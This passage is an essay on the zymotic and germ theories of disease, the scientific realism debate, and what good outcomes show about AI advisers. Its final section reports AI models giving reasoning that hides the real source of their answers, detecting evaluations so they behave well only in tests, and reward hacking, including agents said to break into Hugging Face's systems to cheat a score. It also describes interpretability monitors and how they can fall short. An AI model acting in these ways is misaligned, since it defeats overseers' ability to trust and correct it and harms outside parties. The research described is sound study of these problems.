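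The routes of infection explain this order fairly well. In a 1991 review of outbreaks with a known source, water was the source of 83 per cent of those caused by the classical cholera bacterium and 74 per cent of typhoid outbreaks, but under 2 per cent of those caused by ordinary salmonella, which usually spreads in food. Towns improved their water first. By 1911, 98 per cent of the larger English and Welsh towns outside London supplied piped water to nearly every household, but only 56 per cent had flush toilets as widely. Babies could still swallow bacteria from hands, flies and food. In the American cities, filtration reduced infant deaths from diarrhoea by 15 per cent from October to May but made little difference from June to September, when most of these deaths occurred.

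A believer in miasma could explain why health generally improved after a town built sewers, but had no reason to expect cholera to disappear decades before infant diarrhoea. Someone who knew how each microbe spread could have predicted much of that order.

The decline of tuberculosis, on which McKeown based his case, remains the hardest to explain. *Paris*, a 2025 summary by Bonnet, Meslé and colleagues of their research on the city's death records, reports that life expectancy at age one rose by nearly 25 years between 1890 and 1950. The fall in tuberculosis contributed 8 of those years for men and 6 for women, mostly after the First World War. The summary also credits better drinking water with the fall in diphtheria in the 1890s, but diphtheria spreads mainly through coughs and close contact, and the new antitoxin serum is a much more likely cause.

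Farr did not count tuberculosis among the zymotic diseases, but sanitary reformers wanted less crowded, better-ventilated rooms, which would have slowed its spread. The reformers may have prevented some tuberculosis deaths. Economists have not been able to estimate how many, because towns kept accounts of their sewers but not of how well bedrooms were ventilated.

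## Does success show that a theory is true?

Sewers and clean water saved many lives in the nineteenth century, and believers in miasma planned many of the projects that provided them. One of these believers might reasonably have argued in 1880 that a theory that had led to so much good could not be entirely wrong. Philosophers of science have debated a more careful version of this argument since the 1970s, and the zymotic theory has become one of their test cases.

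### The miracle argument and Laudan's list

Scientific realism is the view that the success of a mature theory is good evidence that it is at least approximately true. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam defended it as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Fahrbach applies the argument to medicine in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*. Infectious diseases have behaved on many occasions as if microbes and parasites caused them. If the cause were something else entirely, the success of germ theory would be a miracle.

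In the best-known reply, *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) lists a dozen theories that were once successful although the things they described do not exist. The list includes humoral medicine and the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory that we still think described real things, about six did not. He also pointed out that a theory can be roughly right and fail for a long time, as continental drift did for some thirty years.

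Many philosophers read the list as a pessimistic induction: most successful theories of the past were false, so today's probably are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* identifies two flaws in this argument. Nobody has a good way to count theories, so the ratio of six to one has no clear basis, and the argument leaves out the evidence for current theories. Hardly anyone would put humoral medicine on a par with modern medicine. It is harder to answer the more modest argument that if false theories have often succeeded, success is not enough to show that a theory is true.

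*On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023) discusses another weakness of the miracle argument. Suppose that scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 10 are true, and that all the true theories succeed, along with 5 per cent of the false ones. The successful theories then include 10 true ones and about 50 false ones, so a successful theory has only about a one in six chance of being true, even though false theories rarely succeed. Realists can answer that scientists do not pick theories at random, and that a theory they take seriously starts with much better odds than one in a hundred.

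Humoral medicine is a poor example for Laudan's purpose. He counts a theory as successful if it makes largely correct predictions, leads to effective interventions and passes standard tests. Humoral physicians could explain almost anything, but their main interventions, bleeding and purging, rarely helped. Their theory mostly fitted facts they already knew, such as winter coughs. McAllister (1993) observes that fitting known facts is no reason to believe a theory, because it is easy to construct false premises that lead to a few true conclusions.

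### Stricter standards of success

Realists have tried to shorten Laudan's list by setting stricter criteria than he did. An early one was to count only theories from mature sciences. According to *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate* (Elliott, 2023), this was meant to exclude cases such as humoral medicine, which came before anything like modern scientific method. Laudan had already objected that realists usually define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes it true by definition that mature theories survive.

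A better rule is to count only use-novel predictions. *The Machine Scientists*, an essay on early mechanical theories of medicine, argues that requiring theories to predict as well as explain would remove some of them from Laudan's list, including humoral medicine. The prediction should also be risky. In Elliott's example, a forecast of rain in Scotland at some time in 2024 deserves no credit, but a correct forecast of 6 millimetres in one village on one afternoon deserves a lot.

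Some false theories pass even this test, so many realists now defend only the claims in a successful theory that produced its successes. This position is called selective realism. For example, chemists who thought that heat was a fluid called caloric correctly predicted that all gases expand at the same rate when heated. Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, replies that they needed only the true claim that heating a gas makes its particles push each other apart, not the claim that heat is a fluid.

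Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham, made the standard stricter still in 2013. If a manager predicts that an aircraft will not take off because its passengers are 50 kilograms too heavy, the prediction needs only the weaker claim that they are too heavy. A critic of realism must therefore find a prediction that still needs a false claim after that claim has been weakened as far as the prediction allows. In *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, Vickers adds that a claim can play a real part in a theory without deserving belief.

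### Tulodziecki's case for the zymotic theory

Tulodziecki argues that the zymotic theory meets even Vickers's standard. She finds three claims behind its correct predictions, and says that germ theory kept none of them:

| Claim | What it added to the predictions | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotting organic matter gives off the cause of disease | Disease should be worst near sewage, marshes and river mud | Each infectious disease needs its own microbe, which rot does not create |
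| This matter hangs in the air | The air of unhealthy districts should contain more of it | Town air does contain organic matter, but that matter does not cause cholera |
| People catch disease from it through the air | Deaths should fall where the vapour is thinner, as on high ground | People swallow cholera bacteria in water or food |

Robert Angus Smith tested the prediction about air and found that the amount of organic matter in it differed by a factor of about 22 between areas of town. In Manchester, the districts with the most organic matter in their air also had the highest death rates. The result about height comes from William Farr's law of elevation. Tulodziecki argues that deriving these results requires all three claims. The claim about decay is needed to explain why one district would have bad air rather than another, and the claim about air is needed to explain why height would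 matter.

The predictions were also use-novel, since the miasma theory was much older than Smith's measurements and Farr's figures. She doesn't think anyone could weaken the claims either, because the zymotic theorists knew so little about the chemistry of miasma that their theory referred only to whatever decaying matter gives off. She concludes that, by Vickers's own rule, a realist in 1855 should have believed in miasma.

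Smith's result is weaker support than it looks. His measurements confirmed that filthy places had dirty air, but few people had doubted that. Death rates within a city do not differ by anything close to a factor of 22, so his measurements can have matched them only in rank order. The dirtiest districts were also the poorest and most crowded, so almost any theory of disease would lead us to expect more deaths there.

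### A weaker claim that survived

Selective realists can reply that one part of the miasma theory survived, the claim that something in sewage harms people exposed to it. The theory implies this claim, and germ theory kept it for cholera and typhoid. Alai's rule provides a way to test the reply. Alai supposes that Newton had explained gravity by demigods who live inside every body and attract each other with exactly the force in Newton's law. All of Newton's predictions would have been correct, but none would have needed the demigods, because the law of force was enough. A realist would like to treat the vapour in the same way, as unnecessary to the miasma theory's successes.

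This works for Farr's main finding. Everyone in 1850 knew that sewage runs downhill, so if something in sewage is harmful, more people should die on low ground, where it collects. That prediction requires no claim about the air. The weaker claim does not predict Farr's exact curve, but neither did the miasma theory. The weaker claim also accounts for Smith's result, because places with more sewage have fouler air whether or not the air does any harm. Tulodziecki therefore seems to be wrong that nobody could weaken the three claims.

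But the surviving claim is only that something in sewage is harmful. It leaves open whether people breathe the harmful thing or drink it, which was what Farr and John Snow disagreed about. A town council that knew only this could still have flushed sewage into a river that people drank from.

The surviving part is also much easier to pick out today than it was in 1850. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that selective realists use current science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is unsurprising that the two lists agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the realist Stathis Psillos replies that the two questions are separate, because historians can work out what produced a theory's success without asking what replaced it. Downhill sewage is a good example for Psillos, since the argument uses only facts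 that Farr had.

Alai accepts that nobody can be certain in advance which claims are essential, but he says realists need to identify the inessential ones only afterwards, when critics bring up an old theory. Peters, in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets for “Selective” Scientific Realism?*, sets a stricter requirement and holds that people should be able to recognize the essential parts at the time. Alai's answer may be enough to defend realism, but it would not have helped an engineer in 1850 decide where to put a water intake.

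### Whether the law of elevation was a real success

Farr's law described the deaths of 1849 and was use-novel in the usual sense. But the prediction was not very risky, because London's lowest districts also had its worst water. Farr had also tried many other factors before he put height first, and a good match is less surprising when someone tests a dozen factors and reports the best.

Tulodziecki accepts that water explains some of the law's success, but only "a fraction" of it. The modern reanalysis that included water supply gives this view some support, because height still had a separate effect. However, leaking wells and cesspools on low ground may explain that effect. Farr's law described the pattern of deaths well, but it was weak evidence that vapour killed people.

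In *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism*, Vickers (2016) argues that a correct prediction should raise our confidence in a theory only to the extent that the prediction would be surprising if the theory were false, and that failed predictions should lower it. His example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who had a wildly wrong theory of the planets but correctly said that Venus was hot. Using plausible figures, Vickers calculates that this success should raise someone's confidence in the theory only from 20 to 31 per cent. Velikovsky also said, wrongly, that Mars was hot. If someone's confidence started at a more generous 77 per cent, that failure would lower it to 27.

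The same sum works for miasma, with invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose that a doctor in 1850 thinks the miasma theory has a 50 per cent chance of being true. He puts the chance that deaths fall with height at 90 per cent if it is true and 70 per cent if it is false. Farr's law should then raise his confidence to

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56 per cent.

During the Great Stink of 1858, London's air was dreadful but mortality was ordinary. Suppose someone who is about 56 per cent confident in the miasma theory gives that outcome a 20 per cent chance if the theory is true and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. His confidence then falls to about 24 per cent. A philosopher who counts only the theory's successes leaves out this fall in confidence.

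Farr made a much riskier prediction during the cattle plague of 1865–66. Rinderpest, a viral disease, was spreading so fast that the politician Robert Lowe expected a calamity. Farr had found that smallpox epidemics slow down in a regular way, and he argued that the cattle plague would soon peak and decline. The *British Medical Journal* rejected this, but he was right. Parliament had ordered the slaughter of infected cattle in the meantime, which probably contributed to the decline.

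This success favours the selective realists, because Farr did not need vapours to make the prediction. He thought that epidemics subside partly because the survivors are more resistant, and epidemiologists still think so. Tulodziecki agrees that this law survived, along with Farr's findings on age and population density. She objects that he had several successful mathematical laws of the same kind and no way to tell which would last. That is a serious problem for structural realism, the view that a successful theory gets the relations between things right even when it is wrong about the things themselves. It is less serious for anyone who asks what else could have produced each relation.

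### Air and disease

In explaining what germ theory rejected, Tulodziecki writes that air is not "a medium for disease transmission". This is wrong as a general statement, because tuberculosis, measles and COVID-19 all spread through the air. Farr counted measles among the zymotic diseases, so the third miasmatic claim Tulodziecki discusses, that air transmits disease, still holds for some of the diseases it covered.

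Correcting the mistake does little to support the miasma theory. The law of elevation was about cholera, which does not spread through the air. People catch measles and tuberculosis by inhaling matter from someone else's lungs or throat, not vapour from a drain. She could restate her point as the claim that air does not carry disease from rotting matter, and most of her argument would stand.

Smith collected moisture from crowded rooms, where people can catch tuberculosis from each other's breath, so some of the link he found between foul air and death may have been causal. He also used the level of carbonic acid gas, now called carbon dioxide, to judge how badly ventilated a room was. People had a better reason to measure the same gas in classrooms during the COVID-19 pandemic, because carbon dioxide is a proxy for exhaled air, which may contain a virus.

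### What a working drain shows

The Venus calculation concerned one theory. To compare two theories, it is easier to work with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result under theory A ÷ chance of the result under theory B).

If both theories make the result equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. For example, if a town builds a sewer that carries its waste downstream of its water intake, a believer in bad air expects cholera to decline because the streets will smell better, and a believer in bad water expects it to decline because people will drink less sewage. When deaths fall, both predictions are correct, so the decline doesn't favor either theory.

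The result does count against other theories. Suppose a third party blames cholera on the weather and thinks the drain is unlikely to make a difference. The table follows a townsman who, like many people in 1850, starts out thinking that bad air is the most likely cause. The starting figures and the chances for the drain are invented. The chances for south London come from John Simon's count of deaths in 45 streets where two water companies supplied equal numbers of houses.

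| | Bad air | Bad water | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that deaths fall after the drain | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Belief after the drain works | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance of the south London result | 0.001% | 2.7% | 0.001% |
| Belief after south London | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.04% |

The drain's success does not change the odds between air and water, which remain six to one in favour of air. But it makes the weather a less likely explanation, so the townsman's belief in bad air rises from 60 to 75 per cent. He has reasoned correctly from good evidence and become more confident in a false theory. Something similar probably happened to many sanitary reformers.

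In south London, the dirtier company's customers had 164 of the 221 deaths. Counting every three deaths as one event, to allow for clusters, gives about 55 events among its customers and 19 among the other company's. If the air or the weather was to blame, each event was equally likely to happen in either company's houses, and the chance of exactly this split is about 1 in 88,000. If the water was to blame, the dirtier company should have more than half the events, but its exact share cannot be derived from the theory. If every share from half to all is treated as equally likely, the chance of this split is about 2 in 75.

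The second probability is about 2,350 times the first, so the result should outweigh all but the strongest initial doubts. Someone who had given the water theory a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true should end up about 70 per cent sure of it.

"Bad water" in the table covers both Simon's theory and Snow's, and the count hardly changes the odds between those two.

### How to find a test that separates two theories

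A test is discriminating when the fraction in the formula is far from 1. It need not be an elaborate experiment, and a large or impressive result does not make it discriminating. London's main drainage was one of the biggest engineering works of the century, but it provided less evidence about how cholera spreads than a count of deaths in 45 streets.

One way to test rival theories is to find a case where they predict different results. People who blamed bad air for disease and people who blamed bad water agreed about most drains, but not about a sewer that emptied just upstream of a waterworks. Those who blamed air would expect health to improve once the streets were clean, while those who blamed water would expect an epidemic. For malaria, the screened hut near Rome provided such a test.

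Defenders of each theory also have to say beforehand what it predicts. Farr could accept the south London result because he supposed that foul water gave off vapour inside people's houses. If defenders of a theory may add an assumption after every result, no test will separate it from its rivals. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination, methodological practices, and realism*, uses another episode from medicine to argue that this danger has limits. A sceptic can often think of a rival theory that fits the same evidence, but has to do so case by case, and there is no guarantee that one will always exist. Farr's indoor vapour was a rival of this kind, and the Hampstead widow's bottle of water counted against it.

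### Whether germ theory is any safer

A pessimist can still say that doctors in 1855 were as confident of the zymotic theory as doctors are of germ theory now. According to the 2024 article *Must Scientific Realists Respond to the Challenge of the PMI?*, the current consensus is that realists owe an answer to this kind of argument. Fahrbach answers that the best current theories, including germ theory, have far more predictive success than any theory that scientists later gave up. He admits that realists in 1700, 1800 or 1900 could also have boasted of doing better than their predecessors, and been wrong. But he thinks the amount and quality of evidence have increased so much over the last few decades that those earlier failures are a poor guide.

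The kind of evidence matters more than the amount. The law of elevation rested on 38 districts in one city, but 3,800 districts would have been no better as evidence for miasma if the low ground always had the worst water. Germ theory has passed tests whose results its rivals would have predicted wrongly, such as Louis Pasteur's filtering of anthrax fluid and the experiment that exposed guinea pigs to air from a tuberculosis ward.

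Asking about particular claims instead of whole theories also helps. In a reply to his critics, Vickers points out that scientists' continuing disagreement about how to classify cancers is no reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer. Likewise, doctors cannot fully explain why some people carry the cholera bacterium without falling ill. They may revise much of what they believe about immunity without ever finding that cholera has a different cause. The pessimist's count of whole theories is also harder to use, since *Abandoning the Realism Debate* finds that the zymotic theory was never defined well enough to say exactly when people gave it up.

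### Consistent and false

The zymotic theory also impressed people because it was coherent. Its account of fermentation in the blood was not needed for any of the predictions about air or height, as Tulodziecki notes, but it gave many facts a common explanation. Diseases varied with the season because fermentation depends on temperature. Children had their own diseases because their blood supposedly differed from adults'. Epidemics were thought to end when too few people with susceptible blood were left.

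These beliefs were largely consistent with each other and with the chemistry of the day, but consistency means only that the beliefs could all be true together. Snow's theory and Max von Pettenkofer's soil theory were each consistent too, yet at most one of the three theories could be wholly right.

Adding detail makes a theory more satisfying but cannot make it more likely to be true, because each new detail may be wrong. If a theory makes six independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Farr made his theory consistent with the deaths in south London by adding indoor vapours, but this new claim needed its own evidence.

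## AI advice that works: what a good outcome shows about the model

William Farr set out his reasons for blaming bad air in print, and his readers could assume that he believed them. AI systems that give advice are harder to judge. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. It can recommend a drug and explain why, but the explanation is just more text, and the calculation behind the recommendation may have been quite different. To work out what good advice shows about a model, people need to keep four things apart:

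| | Galen's barley soup | An AI system that recommends a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Give a feverish patient thin soup | Prescribe the drug |
| Outcome | The patient gets water and some food, which help | The patient recovers |
| Stated reasons | The soup cools and moistens the body | The explanation that the system prints |
| What lies behind the advice | Galen's belief in the humours, which matches his stated reasons | Patterns stored in the system's numerical settings, which may not match the explanation |

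With an AI system, the action and the outcome can be right while the stated reasons, the stored patterns or both are wrong.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, and did so extremely well even for solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would not move.

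Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned the law that produced the orbits. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers gave the network some true forces, trained it to predict the rest, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force didn't depend on distance. A much simpler method recovered Newton's law all five times when they gave it the true masses, positions and velocities.

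Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. This partly answers the objection that a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so no network could work out the force from positions alone. Only the distance changes along a single orbit, so the network needed only to learn how force depends on distance, but it did not learn this.

They found something similar in networks trained on records of the board game Othello. These networks almost always proposed legal moves, but when the researchers trained them to reproduce the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places. The wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to pick a legal move, which was all their training required.

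A small test of three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results. Each model received a planet's positions, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. This is weaker evidence, because the models were not told that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure to its design. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and never properly learned which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training data so that small errors did not build up. Their network then predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits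 in the seventeenth century. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a long curve and instead developed internal quantities that matched Newton's forces.

Transformers can therefore learn the law, but good predictions do not show that they have. Someone who saw only the predicted positions would have little reason to prefer the network that calculated forces to the one that fitted ellipses. The difference would matter to an engineer applying the network to a new problem, just as the difference between acid and vitamin C mattered only when the navy replaced lemons with limes.

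### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but nobody could read what they had learned. Another program produced readable rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

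The rule was true of the hospital's records. Asthmatics noticed breathing trouble and went to hospital sooner, and doctors considered them high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. As *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains, their risk was lower only because doctors treated them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that was saving them.

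Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, points out that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, since it was trained on the same kind of records. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they did not know what similar patterns the network contained. They judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose a less accurate statistical model that they could read.

They were right to worry about other patterns. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that a later, readable model also predicted a lower risk for patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana considers it a good model for a health insurer, who only needs to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to change that care needs to repair the model first. Farr's law of elevation was likewise suited to predicting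 deaths under existing conditions, not to deciding how to change them.

If a hospital had acted on the asthma rule, more asthmatics would have died, and staff who compared predictions with deaths might have noticed that the predictions were wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more troubling possibility, in which doctors harm patients by acting on a model that still looks accurate afterwards.

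Suppose that a hospital gives an exhausting cancer treatment to everyone. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive for six months, so doctors decide to spare them the treatment. In this invented example, those patients were the ones it helped most:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Model's prediction of survival | 60% | 40% |
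| Survivors when everyone is treated | 60 | 40 |
| Survivors when only slow-growing tumours are treated | 60 | 20 |

Twenty more people die, but the model seems to have improved. A common measure of accuracy is how often a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 60 to 71 per cent after the change.

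The hospital could notice that only 20 per cent of the second group survived, when the model had predicted 40. But the prediction would have been just as wrong if doctors had responded to it by giving those patients extra care and 60 per cent had survived, so the size of the error does not show whether the model did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model whose percentages stay correct both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing. To find out whether the model helps, a hospital has to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors do not.

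### Explanations that do not match the calculation

Unlike the pneumonia programs, which gave no reasons for individual patients, language models can give reasons for their answers, and researchers have compared these reasons with what happens inside the model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the answer, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method is valid, but the network had not used that method.

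That mismatch is harmless, because a reader can check the sum using the school method. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied a more worrying mismatch in the same year. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a note attributed to a professor, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer and no sign that it came from the hint.

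A stated reason can support a model's conclusion or describe how the model reached it. In mathematics only the support matters, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, however the model found it. But a patient who cannot check the argument for medical advice also depends on how the model reached it. When she reads that a drug suits her kidneys, she is relying on the model to have taken them into account.

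Written reasoning is still useful evidence. On a hard problem, a model may need to write out its steps to reach the answer, so a serious fault is more likely to appear in those steps. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that this advantage is shrinking, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

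### The case for trusting tested treatments

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. They trust these drugs because the drugs have passed tests. London thinks doctors have often done harm by trusting a plausible theory instead. He thinks regulators should check whether a system is accurate and reliable at a particular task, and restrict it to the tasks it has been tested on.

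The histories of bleeding and of Lind's lemons give him a good deal of support. If the navy had refused to issue lemon juice until someone understood why it worked, sailors would have waited until the twentieth century for it.

In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) draw a related lesson from nineteenth-century public health and apply it to social media. They argue that society first needs ways to measure harm across populations, even before anyone has a solid causal explanation, and that companies should test product changes with randomized trials. They also want researchers to develop explanations alongside the measurements. Farr's career suggests why, since he worked for years with excellent measurements but explained them incorrectly.

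A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is the kind of test London has in mind. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI, in which software first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those that scored highest. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using the AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent rarer with AI, but chance could explain that difference. Earlier results showed that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

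This trial provides far better evidence than anyone had for bleeding, or for most of London's sewers. It justifies using the software in Swedish screening, although nobody can say exactly which features of a scan the software responds to. But the trial tested one AI system together with the scanners and radiologists involved. If a clinic buys a different scanner, or the maker updates the software, the result may still hold, but the trial alone cannot show that it will. A theory of what the software detects would help the clinic judge which changes need a new trial.

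London's comparison with drugs is weakest here. Aspirin is the same chemical from year to year and affects people in much the same way inside and outside a trial. But companies replace AI models every few months, and a language model can behave differently in situations that resemble a test.

### Prescribing acne treatment in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles in an app from Nolla Health, a New York company. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot covers creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that the app refers severe or complicated cases to a doctor.

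ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of review:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
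| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events.

These checks cover what the system prescribes and whether it hurts anyone. They do not test why it chose a treatment, and London would say they don't need to. The permission is also narrow, as he recommends. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and forbids the company to use it for any service outside its proposal. It does not let the company disclaim liability for harm from the system's advice, and it says that Utah is not endorsing the technology.

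The numbers are small, however. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If none of 500 does, the limit is about 0.6 per cent. In the third stage, if the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is a bad mistake with no immediate side effect, the monthly sample has a one in ten chance of including it. Over a year with 12 such mistakes, the chance that physicians see at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent.

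Agreement with physicians shows only that the system does what physicians would do. A machine that ordered bleeding for every patient with pneumonia would have passed this test in 1800. Neither of the company's two targets measures whether the acne clears up, and topical treatments often take two or three months to work, so the first stage could end before they do. Even if patients improve, some of the change may be regression to the mean.

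This is probably good enough for acne. Researchers have already tested the treatments in trials, so the system only has to match patients to them, and a wrong cream seldom does lasting damage. The same three stages would be much less reassuring for a drug whose rare side effects can kill.

Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts think AI prescribers should meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. Examiners test medical students' reasoning, partly because a student who can explain a treatment correctly will probably cope with a patient unlike any in the textbook. They cannot safely infer the same about a language model, because its explanation may have little to do with how it chooses treatments.

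### What outcomes and consistency leave untested

Utah's physicians can recognize a bad prescription for acne, but people will increasingly ask AI for advice they cannot judge themselves, such as advice about an unfamiliar drug or a new economic policy. They may then rely on two kinds of check. An outcome check compares what happens after people follow the advice with what would have happened otherwise. A consistency check looks for contradictions, for example by rephrasing the same question or asking several models.

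Checking advice by its results works best when the results come quickly and many people can take part in a comparison. A government that follows AI advice on a new tax gets one result, years later, and cannot see what would have happened otherwise. The advice may also harm people whom nobody is counting, as happened when Londoners flushed their sewers into the Thames. And a good result is often only weak evidence that the model's reasons were sound, because a model with faulty reasons may also give advice that works.

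Passing a test may also show only that the model recognized it as a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate dropped to zero. The model had become much better at detecting tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted some of the internal activity associated with this detection and ran the tests again, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Interfering with a network in this way may itself cause some bad behaviour, so 8 per cent is not a precise estimate of what the model would do outside a test, but the increase was a good reason not to believe the original result of zero.

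A system can also score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) gives an extreme example. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The score was a proxy for the ability OpenAI wanted to measure, and the agents found a way to raise the score without improving the ability.

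Consistency checks can miss errors that models share. Suppose that three models each give wrong advice in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in only one case in 1,000. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a flaw in records that all three learned from, they will be wrong together in at least 80 cases in 1,000. For example, if a hospital had checked the pneumonia rule about asthma against the neural network, the network's predictions would probably have matched it.

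Contradictions are more informative than agreement. The network's five different formulas for gravity cannot all be right, so Vafa and colleagues could have concluded that something was wrong without knowing Newton's law. If the network had produced the same formula five times, they would have needed to compare it with real forces before trusting it.

### Looking inside the model

Because outcomes and consistency leave much about a model unknown, researchers in a field called interpretability try to examine its calculations directly. A network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate these lists into text. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn a list of numbers into a written description,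 and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the team used this method to look for problems. They found cases where the descriptions showed the model treating a situation as a test, although its output didn't mention one. They also gave the method to AI agents trying to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

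The descriptions could still be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. A description might mix true information with invented detail, so they confirmed their main findings by other methods.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, uses a simpler approach. Its researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it, which they say can monitor a model as it runs. These detectors may catch cheating that an outcome check would count as a success. But the signal is a proxy, so someone has to keep checking that it still appears when the model cheats, particularly after further training.

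Nobody can yet read everything that a large model has learned. Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic used to aim to fully understand how networks work, but has moved towards research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a similar change there. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

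Interpretability has helped most with questions about what a model is responding to, such as whether it has detected a test or used a shortcut. It helps less with judging whether what the model has learned about the world is true. The doctors who read the asthma rule saw that it was dangerous because they already knew asthma makes pneumonia worse. Vafa and colleagues could compare their network with Newton's law because they knew the law, and they list the need for a known answer as a limitation of their method. Farr's theory was completely open to inspection, and most doctors who read it found it convincing.

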